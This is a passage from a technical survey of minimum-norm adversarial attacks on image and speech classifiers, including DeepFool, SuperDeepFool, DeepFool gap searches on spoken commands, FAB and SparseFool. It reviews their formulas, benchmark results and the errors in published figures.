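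The paper reports these effects as 50% for DeepFool, 9% for DDN and 4% for SuperDeepFool and ALMA. These percentages appear to be differences between median lengths multiplied by 100 (for DeepFool, 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50), so they understate the relative increases, which on ResNet-18 are 125% for DeepFool, 56% for DDN and 21% for ALMA.

DeepFool's error is larger on the network with pooling, even though that network has the smaller Hessian norm relative to its gradient (15 against 23). Curvature at the input is therefore not enough to predict how well DeepFool will do.

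### Adversarial training with SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool is fast enough to generate perturbations during training. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then on perturbed ones for 60 more. They limited the attack to six iterations and the perturbations to a length of 2.6. The network's accuracy on unperturbed images was 90.8%, compared with 89.0% for a network given the same kind of training with DDN.

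| Attack used for measuring | Median, trained with SuperDeepFool | Median, trained with DDN |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| FAB | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| FMN | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| ALMA | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| SuperDeepFool | 1.01 | 0.73 |

The gain is 37% to 49% under four of the five attacks. The paper gives 28% to 35%, which are again the plain differences between medians. The fifth attack, FMN, shows no gain, but its medians are far above the others on both networks, so its result is weak evidence about either network. DDN, FAB and ALMA all show the gain, so it does not come from overfitting to SuperDeepFool.

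They also tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks that measures robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Under the L∞ norm, at the common budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 38.1% for the network trained with SuperDeepFool and 29.6% for the one trained with DDN. The L2 results are less even:

| L2 budget | Trained with SuperDeepFool | Trained with DDN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83.1% | 78.1% |
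| 0.4 | 79.7% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| 0.6 | 63.9% | 61.7% |

With 1,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of more than one percentage point, so the difference at 0.5 could be due to chance. The first network loses 11.6 points between budgets of 0.4 and 0.5 but only about 4 in each neighbouring interval. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues do not explain this irregularity.

The abstract of the 2023 version describes the resulting robustness to minimal L2 perturbations as state of the art. The 2024 version is more modest. It aims to compare attacks within plain adversarial training and leaves combinations with stronger training methods to future work. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the best network in the paper's AutoAttack tests reached 82.3%, well above 68.1%.

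### A faster AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and its targeted version of projected gradient descent requires especially heavy computation. In AutoAttack++, Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues replace that attack with SuperDeepFool, limited to ten iterations. If a perturbation is longer than the budget, they scale it down to fit. The scaled perturbation can still work if the original overshot the decision boundary, but a minimal perturbation that exceeds the budget no longer crosses the boundary after scaling.

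The 2023 version compares the two ensembles on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks (R1 to R4) and one normally trained network (S), at an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Network | AutoAttack: robust accuracy | Gradients | AutoAttack++: robust accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 82.3% | 1,259 | 82.1% | 600 |
| R2 | 76.1% | 1,469 | 76.1% | 668 |
| R3 | 63.4% | 1,240 | 62.2% | 432 |
| R4 | 67.6% | 934 | 68.4% | 715 |
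| S | 0% | 209 | 0% | 121 |

The saving ranges from a factor of 1.3 to 2.9. Each robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, so the lower figure is the better estimate. AutoAttack++ is better on R3, but on R4 it missed at least 0.8% of the images on which AutoAttack succeeded. In the 2024 version, some rows differ by several percentage points, so one ensemble's score cannot replace the other's in a ranking.

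A second variant keeps all four original attacks and runs SuperDeepFool before them. It was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack because the slower attacks had fewer images left to process. This variant is the safer choice for measurement, since it preserves the ensemble's coverage. The speed gain grew with the perturbation budget, as one would expect if SuperDeepFool succeeds on more images when the budget is larger.

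*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) sped up evaluation by choosing target classes differently. AutoAttack chooses them by the classifier's confidence, whereas MALT chooses them by assuming that the classifier is almost linear around the input. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT ran five times faster than AutoAttack, matched its successes and fooled the networks on additional images. A linear approximation can therefore help choose which class to attack, even where it gives a poor estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

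### Remaining limits and later use

SuperDeepFool works only for the L2 norm, and Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues leave other norms to future work. They also warn that it can fail under gradient masking, which occurs when a network's gradients do not point towards perturbations that would fool it. Evaluators normally respond by adapting the attack to the defence. With projected gradient descent, they can often do this by changing the loss. Attacks built on the geometry of the decision boundary have no equally general method of adaptation, so a large distance measured with SuperDeepFool on an unusual defence should be checked with other methods.

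*Adversarial Library* (2025), a third-party collection of attack code, added SuperDeepFool in its February 2025 release. The same release added a version of DeepFool that processes many images in parallel and stops separately for each one.

Independent evidence on SuperDeepFool's accuracy is still scarce. Cinà and colleagues did not rank it in their 2024 comparison of attacks. Scionis and colleagues took their attack code from the Adversarial Library in 2026, but their pool included neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool. Their L2 ensembles use ALMA, a primal-dual method called PDGD and a minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent, and the smallest ensemble uses 4,000 forward and backward passes per image. They build each ensemble by repeatedly adding whatever gives the largest improvement per pass. SuperDeepFool would be a natural candidate for such a pool because it needs only 25 to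 50 gradients, but they did not test whether adding it would shorten any of the distances.

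## Trying other class directions on spoken commands

At every step, DeepFool computes a direction for each rival class but follows only one. In *Exploring Gaps in DeepFool in Search of More Effective Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Vadillo, Santana and Lozano tested the rejected directions. If the linear approximation is inaccurate, one of these might reach a different class, or change the label with less perturbation. DeepFool has already computed all the gradients, so each test needs only one forward pass.

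They define a gap as a direction that DeepFool did not choose but that changes the label with the same amount of perturbation. An exactly linear classifier has gaps only when two classes tie for nearest. Otherwise, DeepFool's step is the only one of its length that reaches the boundary.

### Two ways to search for gaps

Let a be the original label, l the class that DeepFool chooses at the current point xᵢ, and rᵢ the step it takes there. For each class j, let ŵⱼ = w′ⱼ/‖w′ⱼ‖ be the gradient of its margin function at xᵢ, scaled to length 1.

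Gap Finder Local Search starts from the current point and moves the length of DeepFool's step in each of the other directions. It finds a gap if

label(xᵢ + ‖rᵢ‖ŵⱼ) ≠ a for some j ≠ l

The tested points lie on a sphere of radius ‖rᵢ‖ around xᵢ.

Gap Finder Global Search keeps the total perturbation the same length. For each class, it takes the perturbation so far and adds the full step to that class's linearised boundary:

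pⱼ = (xᵢ − x₀) + |f′ⱼ| w′ⱼ/‖w′ⱼ‖²

DeepFool's own total after the step is pₗ. The search rescales every other pⱼ to the length of pₗ and finds a gap if

label(x₀ + (‖pₗ‖/‖pⱼ‖) pⱼ) ≠ a for some j ≠ l

These points lie on a sphere of radius ‖pₗ‖ around the original input.

At the first step xᵢ = x₀, so both searches test the same points, but they can differ at later steps. The table gives two cases in which the boundary is flat, DeepFool has moved straight towards it, and the direction of another class is 60 degrees away from DeepFool's. The last three rows give each end point's distance from x₀, measured perpendicular to the boundary.

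| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the last step | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Length of DeepFool's last step | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Estimated distance from xᵢ to the other class | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Distance from x₀ to the boundary | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Reached by DeepFool | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Reached by local search | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Reached by global search | 0.83 | 1.09 |

In case 1, only local search finds a gap. The other class is far away, so global search adds a long sideways step and then loses some of its progress toward the boundary when it shrinks the whole perturbation. In case 2, only global search finds a gap. The earlier steps make up most of the perturbation, so the global candidate almost coincides with DeepFool's end point and also crosses the boundary.

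### The speech experiment

Vadillo and colleagues ran both searches on the Speech Commands dataset, which contains one-second recordings of single words, each stored as 16,000 values. They used ten commands (yes, no, up, down, left, right, on, off, stop and go) and two further classes, Unknown for any other word and Silence for clips without speech. They took 500 clips per class from the training set, 6,000 in all. They ran ordinary DeepFool on each clip and applied both searches at every step. They repeated this with the L2 length of the perturbation limited to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

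The classifier was a small convolutional network of a standard design for this task. *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification* (Vadillo and Santana, 2019) describes one such network in more detail. That network first converts the waveform into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise how the sound's energy is spread over frequencies in each short stretch of time. Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer then classify these coefficients, with a test accuracy of 85.5%. The attack computes gradients back to the waveform, so DeepFool linearises the conversion as well as the layers that follow it.

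The length limits probably stopped few attacks. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) used the same task and a version of DeepFool that targets a chosen class. This attack could fool a similar network on 62.8% of inputs within a length of 0.01, 87.5% within 0.05, 92.5% within 0.10 and 94.9% within 0.15.

### How often gaps appeared

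The table gives the gap paper's results for a limit of 0.15. The last-step columns show the share of gaps that appeared at the step where DeepFool itself changed the label.

| Original class | Clips with a local gap | At the last step | Clips with a global gap | At the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 31.2% | 81% | 9.2% | 50% |
| Stop | 29.8% | 88% | 8.6% | 77% |
| Off | 31.4% | 84% | 22.2% | 65% |
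| On | 32.0% | 86% | 7.8% | 64% |
| Right | 22.4% | 90% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Left | 28.8% | 79% | 6.4% | 44% |
| Down | 27.0% | 84% | 8.0% | 55% |
| Up | 30.6% | 88% | 7.4% | 76% |
| No | 27.6% | 81% | 6.8% | 43% |
| Yes | 28.4% | 91% | 14.2% | 64% |
| Unknown | 27.2% | 82% | 6.6% | 42% |
| Silence | 8.2% | 76% | 41.2% | 74% |

Local search found gaps for roughly 30% of the clips in most classes, while global search found them for under 10% in nine of the twelve. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that the accumulated perturbation approximates the minimal one better than the individual steps do. The lower global rate could also come from how global search builds its candidates, as in case 1 above.

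The gaps were of little use to an attacker. For fewer than 1% of the inputs, a gap led to a different wrong class from the one DeepFool reached. When DeepFool could not fool the network within the limit, local gaps never did, and global gaps did for fewer than 1% of the inputs. DeepFool rarely failed, so there was little room for improvement here.

Vadillo and colleagues also compared perturbation lengths, using the shortest gap for each clip, and found a negligible reduction. The searches could hardly have found a large one. A global gap at the last step is exactly as long as DeepFool's perturbation, and so is any gap in an attack that takes only one step. A local gap at a later step can be shorter. In case 1 its total length is 0.917, compared with 1.00 for DeepFool, but a line search along DeepFool's own direction would give 0.85. Measuring how much a gap could shorten the perturbation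 would require a line search along the gap's direction too, which neither search includes.

Global gaps that appear before the last step are more promising, because DeepFool has not yet changed the label at that length and usually has to go further. According to the table, about 4% of all clips had such a gap. The saving can still be tiny if DeepFool was already just short of the boundary. The published plots of the length differences omit outliers, so a large saving on a few clips would not appear in them.

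### Why gaps appear at the last step

DeepFool stops once the label changes, so at every step before the last, its chosen direction has failed to change the label. Another direction would have to change it with a step of the same length. At the last step, the chosen direction does change the label, and the other directions partly point the same way.

What they share is the term that lowers the original class. Let gₖ be the gradient of the logit of class k, so that w′ⱼ = gⱼ − gₐ. Then

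w′ⱼ·w′ₗ = gⱼ·gₗ − gⱼ·gₐ − gₗ·gₐ + ‖gₐ‖²

If the class gradients are orthogonal and all have length g, the first three terms are zero and the product is g². The squared length of each direction is 2g², and therefore

cos(w′ⱼ, w′ₗ) = g²/(2g²) = 1/2

This is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space of 16,000 dimensions would be almost perpendicular. The cosine is also 1/2 if the class gradients are not orthogonal but every pair has the same cosine ρ < 1, because the factor 1 − ρ cancels. It is higher if the original class has a longer gradient than the others. For example, it is 4/5 if the gradients are orthogonal and gₐ is twice as long as the rest.

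A step towards class j therefore also moves the input towards the boundary of class l, at least half as fast in these examples. This could explain why nearly all gaps lead to the class that DeepFool was about to reach anyway.

It also connects gaps to length error. If the boundary is flat and a distance d away, a step of length s crosses it only if cs is at least d, where c is the cosine of the angle between the step and the normal. For another direction to cross, DeepFool's last step must be at least twice as long as necessary if c is 1/2, and at least 25% too long if c is 4/5. Each clip has ten other directions to try, and only one has to be close enough to DeepFool's, so the highest of the ten cosines matters most.

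Among the 500 Go clips, 126 had a local gap at the last step. Many of these steps probably went well past the boundary, although the overshoot may be small relative to the whole perturbation if the earlier steps covered most of the distance. Some of the overshoot may have been deliberate, since Vadillo and Santana lengthened every DeepFool step by 10% in their 2019 experiments. The formulas in the gap paper omit this factor, but if the code kept it, a direction with a cosine above 0.91 would cross a flat boundary even with a perfect linear estimate.

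Short attacks could be a simpler explanation for the clustering, since any gap in a one-step attack is at the last step by definition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three steps on images, and the gap paper gives no step counts for speech. But the table shows that one-step attacks can't explain most of the local gaps for Go. Both searches test the same points at the first step, so any gap in a one-step attack counts as both local and global. Only 23 Go clips had a global gap at the last step, so at least 103 of the 126 local gaps came from attacks with two or more steps.

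### The Silence clips

Silence shows the reverse pattern, with local gaps for 8.2% of the clips and global gaps for 41.2%. Its global rate also rises with the length limit, from 22.4% at 0.05 to 31.2% at 0.10 and 41.2% at 0.15. In the other classes, the global rate rises by at most 2.6 percentage points over the same range.

Silence clips seem to need larger perturbations than clips from other classes. Vadillo and Santana had already found this class hard to attack with a universal perturbation, a single perturbation meant to work on many inputs. Their best one for Silence fooled the network on 19% of new Silence clips, compared with 50% to 84% for the other classes.

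One would expect many global gaps and few local ones if DeepFool approached the boundary in a long series of steps and barely crossed it, as in case 2. The conversion to cepstral coefficients could cause this because it includes a logarithm of the energy. The logarithm is very steep for a quiet sound but soon flattens as the energy rises, so a linear step stops short.

As a simplified example, suppose the label changes when the amplitude x at some frequency rises by 0.019, and the margin function is the logarithm of x minus the logarithm of the boundary amplitude. If x starts at a quiet 0.001, the boundary is at 0.020, and DeepFool's steps take x to 0.004, 0.010, 0.017 and 0.0198. If x starts at 0.1, the boundary is at 0.119, and the first step takes x to 0.117.

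Without step counts, we can't confirm that Silence attacks take more steps. If they do, a global gap in this class is weak evidence that a much shorter perturbation exists, because the alternative perturbation is nearly the same as DeepFool's.

### Was DeepFool close to the minimum?

Vadillo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. DeepFool's linear approximation may have been highly accurate on this network, making its perturbations close to optimal. Alternatively, the boundary of one class may have been much closer than the others, so that different directions led to the same class.

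Some evidence supports the second explanation. For most original classes, DeepFool changed the label to one or two particular classes more often than to the rest. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found a similar preference on the same task. They built ten universal perturbations by adding up DeepFool perturbations, and in nine of the ten, Left or Unknown was a dominant wrong class. When they barred DeepFool from targeting Left, Unknown was dominant in nine of ten new perturbations. When they barred both, Up, Right and Go became the dominant classes.

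They also converted the DeepFool perturbations of individual clips to changes in the cepstral coefficients and looked for directions that these changes had in common. For 42 of the 50 leading directions, more than half of the clips that changed label became Left or Unknown. It is therefore plausible that many clips are close to the boundaries of these classes. But even if DeepFool chose the nearest class, its path to that class could still be longer than necessary.

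The first explanation, that DeepFool was nearly optimal, needs stronger evidence than a shortage of useful gaps. With two classes, there are no rejected directions to test, so neither search can find a gap. Yet in the earlier two-class example with the function (y − 1)eˣ, DeepFool's perturbation was 25% too long. With twelve classes, the searches add only ten directions at each step, all from gradients at the current point, in a space of 16,000 dimensions. The best direction could easily be one they don't test. SuperDeepFool, for example, turns the perturbation towards the gradient at the point where DeepFool ends, which need not resemble any of the gradients at the point before.

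The searches are better at detecting a wrong choice of class. In the earlier example with rivals B and C, DeepFool moved a distance of 1 to reach B, although C was only 0.781 away. Both searches would detect this because a step of length 1 towards C also changes the label, but they would report no reduction in distance because they test only that length. On speech, fewer than 1% of inputs had a gap leading to a different class. This is fairly good evidence that DeepFool rarely made this kind of mistake. A more direct check would be to run the targeted version of DeepFool towards each of the eleven rivals and compare the shortest result with the ordinary version's. Vadillo and colleagues ran targeted attacks, but compared them only with the gaps.

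In later work on images, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used SuperDeepFool to cut the median perturbation to about a third of DeepFool's on networks much deeper than the speech classifier. DeepFool's perturbations were also far better aligned with the boundary's normal in the small LeNet than in ResNet-18. DeepFool may therefore have made smaller errors on the speech network, which would make the negative result on speech compatible with the positive results on images.

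Network size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because SuperDeepFool also found clearly shorter perturbations on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The corrections also differ, since SuperDeepFool computes a new gradient after DeepFool has crossed the boundary, while the gap searches reuse old ones. The gap searches might therefore have found little to improve on the image networks too. Measuring alignment on the speech network, or running SuperDeepFool on the same 6,000 clips, would separate the effect of the network from that of the search.

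The low compute requirement of the gap searches is not much of an advantage either, because testing ten rejected directions takes ten forward passes at every step. Ten forward passes at the end of the attack would be enough for a line search, which would directly reduce the overshoot that last-step gaps seem to reflect.

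## Pixel limits and other norms

The corrections described so far measure perturbations in the L2 norm and ignore the permitted range of pixel values. The solution to the linear problem in each DeepFool step depends on both the norm and the range.

### The linear step in other norms

For a linear margin function with value f′ and gradient w, Hölder's inequality gives |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q‖r‖ₚ for any perturbation r, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lp distance to the boundary is therefore |f′|/‖w‖_q. The table applies this formula to the first example in this report, where w = (3, 4) and f = 20.

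| Norm | Divide the margin by | Smallest perturbation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest weight, 4 | (0, −5) | 5 |
| L2 | Length of w, 5 | (−2.4, −3.2) | 4 |
| L∞ | Sum of the weights, 7 | (−2.86, −2.86) | 2.86 |

The L1 solution changes only the input value with the largest weight, while the L∞ solution changes all of them equally. For p between 1 and infinity, the change to each value is proportional to |wⱼ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 1.01 this power is 100, so a value whose weight is 10% below the largest changes less than 0.003% as much as the value with the largest weight.

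In trained networks, sparsity depends on the algorithm as well as the norm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an L1 attack with a different algorithm at p = 1.01. On most models, the L1 attack changed more input values.

The nearest class can also depend on the norm. Suppose one rival class trails by 1 with gradient (1, 0), and another trails by 1.5 with gradient (1, 1). Their L2 distances are 1 and 1.06, but their L∞ distances are 1 and 0.75, so an attack must use the intended norm from the start. The alignment test is specific to L2, because minimal L1 and L∞ perturbations are generally not perpendicular to the boundary.

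### What clipping does to a linear step

In the earlier example, two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, and the label changes when their sum reaches 1.8. Clipping the L2 step leaves the sum at 1.7, so an attack that clips only once at the end fails. If it clips after every step, the sum rises to 1.75, then 1.775 and so on, approaching the best permitted point, (1, 0.8). In a network, each extra step uses a new gradient and can add sideways movement.

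Ignoring the pixel limits can also lengthen the perturbation by sending the attack towards the wrong class. Suppose the classifier switches to a second rival class when the second pixel falls to 0.2, a distance of 0.3. DeepFool's formula puts the first rival's boundary 0.283 away, so the attack moves towards it, although the nearest permitted point on that boundary is 0.316 away.

In the L1 norm, an attack that clips after every step can get stuck. In this example, the two pixels are the same as before, but the label changes when twice the first value plus the second reaches 2.6. This total starts at 2.3. The L1 step adds 0.15 to the first pixel, which has the larger weight, and clipping reduces the increase to 0.1. The total is now 2.5, and it stays there because every further L1 step raises the first pixel again and clipping undoes the change. The smallest permitted perturbation reaches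 2.6 by adding 0.1 to each pixel.

In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measured the effect of clipping on a VGG-16 network for ImageNet. An L1 version of DeepFool fooled the network on almost every image while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. Clipping reduced the fooling rate to 13%, and clipping at each iteration did not help. They expect clipping to matter much less in the L2 and L∞ norms, where most pixels change only slightly.

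An attack can avoid the problem by enforcing the limits during the search. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compared this with clipping after the search on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They allowed a total L1 change of 4 and capped the change to any single value at 16/255.

| Attack | Success, clipped afterwards | Success, limits enforced during search |
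|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 (fixed-budget) | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN-L1 (minimum-norm) | 3.8% | 91.9% |

FMN is probably affected more because a minimum-norm perturbation ends just past the decision boundary, so even a small reduction can move the input back across it. Clipping only to the pixel range would usually weaken the attack less, because the cap is much tighter than that range.

### FAB step by step

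Croce and Hein built the pixel limits into every linear step of their Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which works in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. One run proceeds as follows, where a is again the original label.

1. At the current point xᵢ, choose the rival class l with the smallest |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖_q. Its linearised boundary is the hyperplane f′ₗ(xᵢ) + w′ₗ·(z − xᵢ) = 0.
2. Find the point on this hyperplane nearest to xᵢ with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and call the displacement to it δᵢ. Do the same from the original input x₀, and call that displacement δ₀.
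3. Set α = min(‖δᵢ‖/(‖δᵢ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), α_max).
4. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + ηδᵢ) + α(x₀ + ηδ₀), and clip the result to the pixel range.
5. If the label has changed, store this point if it is the closest to x₀ so far. Then move back to (1 − β)x₀ + βxᵢ₊₁ and continue.
6. After a set number of iterations, search the line between x₀ and the best stored point.

The projection in line 2 accounts for the pixel limits. In the L2 norm, it moves each pixel by tw′ⱼ, with the same t for all pixels, but stops any pixel that reaches its limit. In the two-pixel example, t = 0.3, which gives (1, 0.8) in one step. The computation takes about as long as sorting the pixel values. If no permitted point lies on the hyperplane, FAB moves to the corner of the pixel range closest to the hyperplane. But the class choice in line 1 ignores the limits, so FAB would also choose the wrong rival in the example above.

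Lines 3 and 4 address direction error by pulling the attack towards the projection of x₀. The pull is weaker when xᵢ is already close to the boundary, because the linearisation is reliable near xᵢ and x₀ may be far away. The factor η makes the step overshoot the hyperplane, which helps the attack cross the boundary. The overshoot adds some length error, which the final search removes. Croce and Hein set β to 0.9 throughout. They used α_max = 0.1 and η = 1.05 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and α_max = 0.05 and η = 1.3 for a reduced version of ImageNet.

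Moving back in line 5 lets the attack correct both errors again. For the function (y − 1)eˣ, DeepFool's perturbation had length 1.25, while the true distance was 1. On this function, FAB with the first set of parameters and no pixel limits crosses the boundary at its third step, with length 1.21. It then repeatedly moves back and crosses again, settling near (−0.094, 1.008), and the final search reduces the length to 1.004. With α fixed at 0, the attack takes longer but settles at nearly the same place, because each move back shrinks the sideways part by 10%. Most of the direction correction in this example therefore comes from line 5.

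In Croce and Hein's own comparison, on an adversarially trained MNIST network, the pull towards x₀ and moving back both helped. The pull improved on DeepFool even without moving back, and it also improved the attack that moved back.

FAB's final search uses linear interpolation to estimate where the line segment between x₀ and the successful point crosses the decision boundary. If the margin is m₁ > 0 at the successful point and m₀ < 0 at x₀, the search should move back towards x₀ by the fraction m₁/(m₁ − m₀) of the segment. The published formula has m₁ + m₀ in the denominator. With m₁ = 1 and m₀ = −3, the correct fraction is a quarter, but the published formula would move the point away from x₀ by half the segment's length. FAB repeats the interpolation three times, which takes three forward passes.

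FAB can also restart from random points near x₀, which may lead it to a different class or part of the boundary. For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein added a version that targets one fixed class per run, so it needs only one gradient per step. With ten target classes, this version almost always did better than the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on MNIST.

### How FAB performed

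Croce and Hein tested FAB on three networks per dataset: one trained normally and two adversarially, in the L∞ and L2 norms. They measured robust accuracy at five budgets for each network and norm. The table averages the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and lower figures mean a stronger attack. EAD is an older, slower attack designed for the L1 norm.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 58.8% | 56.1% | – |
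| SparseFool | – | – | 64.5% |
| C&W | – | 45.1% | – |
| EAD | – | – | 35.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 restarts | 46.1% | 44.9% | 49.5% |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 46.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 45.5% | 35.6% | 29.5% |

FAB's large L2 lead over C&W depends mostly on one MNIST network, which was trained against L∞ perturbations. Without that network, the lead falls from 9.5 percentage points to 1.3, but FAB still leads DeepFool by 9.6 points. Restarts do not explain the lead over DeepFool either. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, at an L2 budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was 51.2% with DeepFool, 42.4% with one FAB run and 41.8% with 100 runs.

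DeepFool's average L2 perturbation was 30% to 33% larger than FAB's on the three CIFAR-10 networks, and the gap was much wider on the deeper WRN-28-10. On the reduced ImageNet, projected gradient descent was slightly stronger than FAB in the L∞ and L2 norms but weaker in L1.

Cinà and colleagues give a broader comparison. Their score measures how close an attack's curve of robust accuracy comes to the curve built from the smallest perturbations found by any attack. A score of 100 means the two curves are equal. Each attack had 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The table shows the scores of the Adversarial Library's version of FAB and the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool on five CIFAR-10 networks.

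| Network | FAB, L1 | FAB, L2 | FAB, L∞ | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 83 | 96.9 | 97.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| Certified defence | 74 | 86.1 | 96.6 | 57.6 | 79.5 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 90 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Obfuscated gradients | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 88 | 95.6 | 98.4 | 50.0 | 59.7 |

FAB finds L2 and L∞ perturbations close to the smallest known on most of these networks, but not on the one with obfuscated gradients. On that network, it changed the label of at least 96% of the images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary.

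This failure limits Croce and Hein's claim that FAB resists gradient masking. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant does not affect FAB or DeepFool. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, projected gradient descent left robust accuracy at 90.2% until the researchers rescaled the logits and enlarged the steps, which lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered it to 0.3% without any adjustment. But being unaffected by logit scaling does not help when the gradients point in misleading directions.

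FAB is still one of the four attacks in the AutoAttack ensemble. In 2026, Shirian and colleagues used the L1 version of AutoAttack as their reference for attack strength. It succeeded on 98.5% of images, compared with 96.2% for APGD-L1 and 95.7% for FMN-L1.

### SparseFool and its flat boundary

SparseFool is designed to change as few pixels as possible. Minimising that number directly is intractable in general, so Modas and colleagues minimise the L1 norm of the perturbation instead. Each round of the attack has three stages.

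1. Run ordinary L2 DeepFool from the current point x to reach a point x_B at the boundary.
2. Compute the normal there, w = ∇fₖ(x_B) − ∇fₐ(x_B), where k is the new label.
3. Find the smallest L1 perturbation r for which w·(x + r) = w·x_B and every pixel value stays within its limits.

The solver for the third stage changes the value with the largest weight |wⱼ| until the image reaches the hyperplane or the value reaches its limit. If the value reaches its limit first, the solver leaves it there and continues with the next largest weight. This prevents the attack from repeatedly returning to a pixel that can't change, as it did with clipping in the L1 example. For a flat boundary, the solver finds the exact L1 minimum. The published solver has no rule for a hyperplane that lies entirely outside the pixel range, a case that FAB handles.

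The flat-boundary assumption matters much more here than in SuperDeepFool, because a sparse perturbation has a larger L2 norm. Reaching a flat boundary by changing a single value requires a change of at least ‖w‖₂/‖w‖_∞ times the L2 distance to it. With equal weights on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this ratio is about 55. Unequal weights reduce it, but the sparse solution can still land far from x_B, where the boundary's normal may be quite different from the one at x_B.

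Modas and colleagues found that one round often failed to change the label, so they repeat all three stages from the new point. They also aim beyond the boundary, at the parallel hyperplane through x + λ(x_B − x), with λ ≥ 1. Larger values of λ raise the fooling rate and reduce the number of rounds, but change more pixels. They used λ = 1 for MNIST and λ = 3 for CIFAR-10. If the boundary were flat, λ = 3 would make the L1 perturbation at least three times as large as necessary. SparseFool has no final search to remove this excess, and no step in later rounds that moves the image back towards the original.

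The original tests compared SparseFool with JSMA, which chooses pixels by their estimated influence on the output, and with the one-pixel attack, which uses evolutionary search. The figures are the median share of pixels changed, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
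| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07% (0.34 s) | 2.25% (6.3 s) | 0.15% (103 s) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.7 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

SparseFool was the fastest of the three, and on four ImageNet networks it fooled every image by changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. But on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 it changed about 13 pixels, while the one-pixel attack needed about two. The one-pixel attack was tested on only 100 images, but the difference is large enough to suggest that SparseFool often changes far more pixels than necessary. It also did poorly in Croce and Hein's L1 tests, which used their own implementation. On the MNIST network trained against L∞ perturbations, robust accuracy at an L1 budget of 12.5 was 96.4% under SparseFool and 0.5% under FAB.

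### Sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains why a linear model is unreliable for sparse attacks. It bounds the error in the predicted effect of changing one pixel by LC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and L limits how fast the gradient changes with that pixel. This error need not be small, because a pixel may move across its whole range.

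The paper also compares predicted and actual changes in the margin at points reached during a search. Their correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, changing the pixels with the largest predicted effect moved the image away from the boundary on average. SparseFool computes its gradients at the boundary instead, so these figures do not measure its error directly, but its solver also prioritizes the pixels with the largest gradients.

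The current standard for this kind of evaluation is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of a gradient attack called sPGD with a random search called Sparse-RS. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) used it on a CIFAR-100 network trained to resist sparse attacks. Robust accuracy was 56.8% and 58.0% under the two sPGD versions, but 41.6% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces an attack that uses gradients to choose candidate pixels but keeps a change only if it lowers the network's actual loss. In 17 of 18 settings, this attack beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it.

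Neither paper includes SparseFool in its comparisons. Cinà and colleagues list it among their attacks but report no score for it. SparseFool is now mainly of historical interest as a way to measure robustness.

### Smooth perturbations

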